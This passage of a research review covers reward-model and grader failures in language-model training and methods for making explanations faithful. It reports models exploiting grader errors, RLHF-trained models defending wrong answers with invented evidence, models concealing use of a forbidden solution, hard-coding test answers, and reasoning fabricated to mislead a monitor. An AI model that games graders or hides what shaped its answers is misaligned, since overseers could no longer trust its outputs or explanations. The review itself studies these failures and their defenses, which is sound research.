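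The gain in medicine may be partly luck, because almost every result comes from a single training run. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine twice with the same settings, and its averages were 23.1 and 26.2, a difference of 3.1 points, which is larger than the 1.9-point gain in the table. The 7.0-point gain in science is more convincing, and smaller models also improved there.

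Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with two runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9.

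Stopping at the peak would have scored higher than training for longer, with or without dropout. The science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the one trained with dropout later averaged 57.4. Finding the peak requires occasional checks with a stronger judge, which are affordable even when scoring every reply with that judge is too expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write replies, and measured how much less probable those replies became without the rubric:

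Δ = average of [log *p*(reply | prompt) − log *p*(reply | prompt and rubric)],

calculated per token. As Δ approaches zero, the model writes much the same replies whether or not it sees the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. But the panel's score came from the same rubrics, so this signal may not reveal harm to a property that they omit.

Dropout has the same limitation. If each criterion is kept with probability 1 − *f*, its average contribution is multiplied by 1 − *f*, but a property with no criterion contributes nothing with or without dropout. Yang and colleagues also measured quality with rubrics, although different ones from those used in training, so their results do not show whether dropout would keep replies concise.

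### Errors that training can find

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that a judge's error rate matters less than whether a model can learn to cause the errors. In one of those studies, reversing the reward on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy on a maths test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

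Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal. Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones. On average, a right answer earns 1 − *a* − *b* more than a wrong one. With 40% of rewards reversed, right answers still earn slightly more, by 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The "python" error is different because the model can produce the word every time.

A judge's accuracy before training therefore does little to predict how accurate it will remain when a model is trained against it. The developer also has to look for mistakes that the model could learn to trigger, and check again as the model's replies change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, retraining judges on known triggers prevented eight collapses in training, but a new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

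Much of the reviewed evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that a better judge can't fix a badly specified rubric, but they rely on Mahmoud and colleagues, so their conclusion isn't independent confirmation.

When a rubric omits part of quality, the developer has to change the rubric or the setup around it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports revising the objective during training. They prove that a person can achieve steady improvement by repeatedly switching the reward to the properties that currently matter most, if the machine wastes no resources and changes slowly enough for the person to respond. The proof assumes the person can tell which properties matter most at each stage. Developers can use criteria kept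 out of the reward, like the physicians' list in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, to detect when one of those properties starts to decline, but only if the criteria include that property.

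## Training explanations on how they read

Training against a reward model that is given only the text favours explanations that sound faithful, even if the rubric includes a faithfulness criterion. An early experiment examined a similar problem with correctness, and the dispute over it was about what the reward model had been given as input.

### Human approval and convincing mistakes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the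 two easiest tests. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

Training hardly improved correctness, but the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
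|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Many later papers cite this as a natural side effect of RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found in the code that the reward model in the story task was never given the story. The model being trained was given only a short opening extract, and GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of these extracts insufficient to answer the question. This setup let the model learn to argue well but not to answer correctly, and when Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter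 about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model and step-by-step reasoning with the old shortened inputs, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text was probably the main problem. However, they repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

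In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that truncating inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the story because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. That fairly describes some training, but it narrows the finding to what can happen when a reward model lacks the source. The rerun suggests that RLHF can improve accuracy when the source is included.

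Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later offered some support for it. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, but on one benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### A solution the model was told not to use

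Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a similar gap in the reward model's input, but for faithfulness instead of correctness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice algebra problems together with a "math book" of three problems and two solutions. One solution was for the problem the model had to solve, and they instructed the model in the prompt not to use the solutions.

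One problem asks how long it takes Roy to take five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. When the book contained an unrelated solution, the model multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. When the book contained the real solution, the model reasoned that Roy takes the first tablet at 0 minutes and the fifth at 60, and answered 60 minutes. Its explanation closely follows the book's solution but never mentions it, so it looks like sound independent work to a reader who sees only the explanation.

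To see what a reward model would favour, Ferreira and colleagues had a larger model write three replies to each of 200 problems, then scored them with a reward model of 27 billion parameters. On average, the scores fell in this order:

1. A right answer that does not mention the solution.
2. A right answer that admits using the solution.
3. A wrong answer that does not mention the solution.

When the prompt didn't ban using the book, right answers scored well whether or not they admitted using it. The reward model was therefore penalising admitted disobedience, which is reasonable given the text it had. But a model that can't solve a problem by itself scores best by copying the solution without saying so. It scores lower if it admits copying, and lower still if it obeys the ban.

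### What selection did

Ferreira and colleagues then let the reward model choose among 16 replies. In a second task, the model chose a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence that named someone's profession. The prompt told the model not to rely on gender stereotypes. For comparison, the researchers replaced the useful solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

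| Share of replies | One reply | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct, solution available | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: correct, solution replaced | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Algebra: acknowledges using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped, profession named | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped, neutral word | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: acknowledges a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

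Most of the accuracy gain in the algebra results probably came from picking better algebra, since selection raised accuracy by 18.4 points with the solution available and by 22.2 points without it. Selection also reduced the advantage of having the solution from 18.8 points to 15.0. The drop in acknowledgment was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. But selection did nothing to correct the lack of acknowledgment, since nearly all the winning replies still failed to mention the book.

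Ferreira and colleagues also report that the share of unfaithful explanations rose as the reward model had more replies to choose from. They measured this by comparing the best reply written with the solution to a random reply written without it. The best reply would be right more often even if the model that wrote it had ignored the solution, so the measure overstates the increase for algebra.

The pronoun results are stronger evidence of harm. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers by 15.7 points when the sentence named a profession but hardly changed it when the sentence used a neutral word, so the profession had much more influence on the selected replies. In one sentence, a file clerk thanks a customer for allowing "him" or "her" to help. The model chose "her", explaining that it was the most neutral option, but chose "him" when the sentence called the clerk a "person".

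Acknowledgment rose by only 7 points in this task, but acknowledgments and stereotyped answers both rose by a little under a third relative to their starting rates. The ratio between them therefore changed little. However, at least 42% of the selected replies gave a stereotyped answer without acknowledging it, compared with at least 33% before selection.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

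Ferreira and colleagues' repair gives the reward model the result of an intervention test:

1. The language model answers the original prompt.
2. It answers again with the solution replaced or the profession neutralised.
3. If the answer changes, a program adds a sentence to the first reply, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
4. The reward model scores the reply with this sentence attached.

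The reward model doesn't need retraining, because it already gives lower scores to replies that admit breaking the instruction. The program also doesn't check whether the reply had already admitted this, so a reply can no longer avoid the penalty by hiding that the solution was used.

One version adds the sentence after any change of answer. A stricter version adds it only if the answer changed from the one the cue favoured (the correct option or the stereotyped pronoun) to another. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model and best-of-16 selection, the stricter version removed 41% of the advantage that the solution gave in algebra and 71% of the extra stereotyping, compared with 9% and 32% for the simpler version. When Ferreira and colleagues added the sentence to every reply, it had little effect, so the benefit came from the information about which replies depended on the cue.

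They also tested preference training. For each prompt, the model wrote ten replies, and training made the highest-reward reply more likely relative to the lowest-reward one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not acknowledge the cue and the answer was correct or stereotyped only when the cue was present. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, first for the model's most likely reply and then for the majority answer among 16 replies.

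| Reward model and what it saw | Algebra, one reply | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, one reply | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, text only | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Same, simpler repair | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Same, stricter repair | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| 27 billion parameters, text only | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
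| Same, simpler repair | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Same, stricter repair | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

Training on text alone made explanations less faithful in most cases, but with the smaller reward model on pronouns, the share of unfaithful explanations fell. The harm evidently depends on which answers a reward model scores highly. The repair worked well on pronouns but did little for algebra, where even the stricter version left the majority answers less faithful than before training.

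The intervention test is also noisy for single replies. In algebra, the untrained model's accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the solution than without it. At least 24.8% of its answers went from wrong to right when the solution was present, so at least 6.7% went from right to wrong. A correct solution is unlikely to mislead the model that often, so some answers probably changed for unrelated reasons.

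The repair also requires the developer to know the cue in advance and to be able to remove it without changing the rest of the question. For the stricter version, the developer must also know which answer the cue favours, which in algebra means having the answer key. In addition, the reward model must already penalise what the added sentence discloses.

Even when it works, the repair mostly teaches the model to stop using the cue. Acknowledgment in algebra was still only 1.8% with the stricter version and best-of-16 selection. This is suitable when the cue is a solution the model is forbidden to use, but it would be the wrong remedy for the warfarin reply if the developer is happy to let the assistant consider a doctor's advice and only wants it to mention doing so.

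### Rewarding the right mentions

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use planted cues to reward disclosure directly. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says the motive was to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now says the motive was to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. Let *I* be 1 if the cue changed the answer and *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the cue, with 0 otherwise. The reward is

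*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise.

The model therefore loses reward for leaving out a cue that mattered and for mentioning one that didn't. The cue mattered in half of the training examples, so always mentioning it would earn the reward only half the time.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer (*I*) and whether the explanation mentioned the cue (*M*). If a cue changes 50 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. For randomly inserted words, training brought the correlation to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. For cues that gave someone's opinion, such as a teacher's view of the right answer, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two numbers for a different training method, so they may be a mistake.

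That other method trained the models on labelled examples to say yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, with a correlation of about 0.54 for inserted words. But the training did not teach them to disclose the influence when they had to explain an answer, and they often wrote that the word had made no difference.

Cheah and colleagues determined which cues mattered only once, before training. As the model changes, a cue that used to alter its answer may stop doing so, and the reward then encourages the model to say falsely that the cue influenced it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies this problem in models trained to say how their answer would change without a cue. It reports that their explanations followed changes in their behaviour even though the training examples stayed fixed. That is encouraging, but recomputing the labels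 during training would address the problem more directly.

The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention the cue. A short explanation has less room for a wrong mention, but it may also leave out context the reader needs. The reward covers only the one inserted cue, so the rest of the explanation could still be incomplete or untrue.

Other researchers avoid planted cues by estimating which word in the input had the most influence. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on one-word explanations chosen this way. It calls these targets "pseudo-faithful" because the method that picks the word only estimates its influence.

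### Routing the answer through the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want the prompt to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the reasoning and *A* the answer, one of their conditions is

*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0,

where *I* is mutual information again. In words, someone who has read the reasoning should learn almost nothing more about the answer by reading the prompt.

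In ordinary training on right answers, each update can strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer. Jia and colleagues tried four ways to prevent this. In CoT Gradient, the most consistent of the four, only the positions of the reasoning text contribute directly to the weight changes. Another method stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is calculated. Neither needs a judge, a second model in the training loop or a known cue.

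They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the explanations mention the guess more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In a second task, models repaired faulty programs and could cheat by writing a table of the expected answers to the visible tests. Every method, including ordinary training, led to about the same amount of cheating. The programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the table. Three of the four methods made the reasoning reveal it much more often, so a judge that read the reasoning could have caught the cheating.

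A mention is weaker evidence in the arithmetic task, because the researchers counted any reasoning that contained the guessed number, which would include a made-up calculation that arrives at it. They therefore also changed the number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured which change affected the answer more. After ordinary training, changing the prompt had the larger effect. After CoT Gradient, changing the reasoning had about as much effect or more, so the number mentioned there did influence the answer.

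But a made-up calculation can also satisfy the condition above. If the reasoning derives the professor's number without crediting the professor, it fully determines the answer and the prompt adds no further information about it, yet the reader still doesn't learn where the number came from.

### Whether the gains carry over

| Method | What it changes | New questions | New kind of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
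| Ferreira and colleagues | What the reward model reads | Small and inconsistent gains | Not tested |
| Cheah and colleagues | The reward | Gains carried over | Weak, in one model and one direction |
| Jia and colleagues | The weight update | Gains carried over | Carried over to hints absent from training |

Ferreira and colleagues applied their algebra models to 300 software questions with the same kind of solution book. The stricter repair reduced the advantage the solutions gave in three of four comparisons, but mostly by no more than the variation between runs.

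Cheah and colleagues' gains held on two datasets not used in training, but they mostly did not carry over to another kind of cue. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinion cues. Training it on opinion cues had no such effect on random words, and Qwen3 8B showed no transfer in either direction. A model trained to mention inserted adverbs may therefore still fail to mention that a doctor's opinion influenced its answer.

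Jia and colleagues have the best evidence on this point. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints in testing. The model followed the hints about as often with CoT Gradient as with ordinary training. But among the answers that followed a hint, mentions of the hint became rarer during ordinary training and stayed common with CoT Gradient. They tested only one model and one new kind of cue, and nobody has compared the three approaches on the same task.

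These researchers trained models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and in most tests they planted a single cue that they could recognise. A frontier model might respond to many weak influences at once.

The measurements also depend on detecting acknowledgments. Ferreira and colleagues used a larger Llama model for this and checked 100 of its verdicts in each task. It was right on 95% in algebra and 79% for pronouns, where it often reported acknowledgments that weren't there. Its 5% error rate in algebra is higher than the acknowledgment rate measured there, both before and after selection. Cheah and colleagues instead searched for forms of the inserted word, which is more predictable but misses paraphrases.

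### Leaving the explanation out of the reward

Rewarding a model for how well its explanations score can teach it to write misleading ones. Ferreira and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored the reasoning throughout training, and the model being trained learned to fabricate reasoning that misled the monitor. A developer could avoid this incentive by rewarding only the answer.

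The evidence on that option is mixed. Jia and colleagues' ordinary training rewarded only answers or test results, yet hint use still became harder to see. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that training image-processing models for accuracy generally made their reasoning less consistent with their answers. Consistency is different from faithfulness, but an explanation that contradicts an answer is unlikely to report what caused that answer. When the researchers gave credit only for right answers with consistent reasoning, the models learned shortcuts that satisfied this requirement.

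Other results are more favourable. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises earlier work in which rewarding right answers raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful, which does not necessarily mean that faithfulness declined. Cheah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McMillan and colleagues in which RLHF improved faithfulness in some settings.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests when to expect each result. It measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning and whether the reasoning was enough to check the answer. Both tended to fall substantially on tasks where training raised accuracy by less than 50 points, but they improved where it rose by more. The paper proposes that models can solve many of the tasks without written reasoning, so training can raise accuracy without improving what they write. On tasks with very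 large gains, the model may have had to learn to use its reasoning. Before training, a developer can test whether a model needs written reasoning for a task by checking how well it does when it has to answer immediately.
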